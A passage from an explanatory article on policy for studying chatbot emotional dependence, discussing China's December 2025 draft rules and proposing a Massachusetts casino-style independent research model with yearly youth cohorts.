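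Draft rules published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 would put more of the work on companies. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, intervene when someone shows signs of addiction, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. To do this properly, a company would have to observe its users over time. But the draft gave outside researchers no right to see the results, and assessing users in order to intervene can become a form of surveillance.

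Massachusetts offers a model for filling the gap. Its 2011 law allowing casinos required the state's gambling regulator to commission research every year, and casinos pay into a public health fund. University researchers conducted the MAGIC cohort study under this arrangement. The law also provides for casinos to supply customer-tracking data for research, with identities removed. A similar law for chatbots could charge large developers a fee, have a regulator choose the researchers, and require companies to supply usage summaries for people who consent.

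A regulator may not be neutral either, since Massachusetts earns tax from its casinos and a government that wants a strong AI industry could also prefer reassuring results. The researchers would therefore need guaranteed funding for many years and the right to publish whatever they find. They can no longer survey the whole population before chatbots arrive, as Massachusetts did before its casinos opened. But a study that enrolled a new group of 11-year-olds every year could still measure many of them before they first turned to a chatbot for company.
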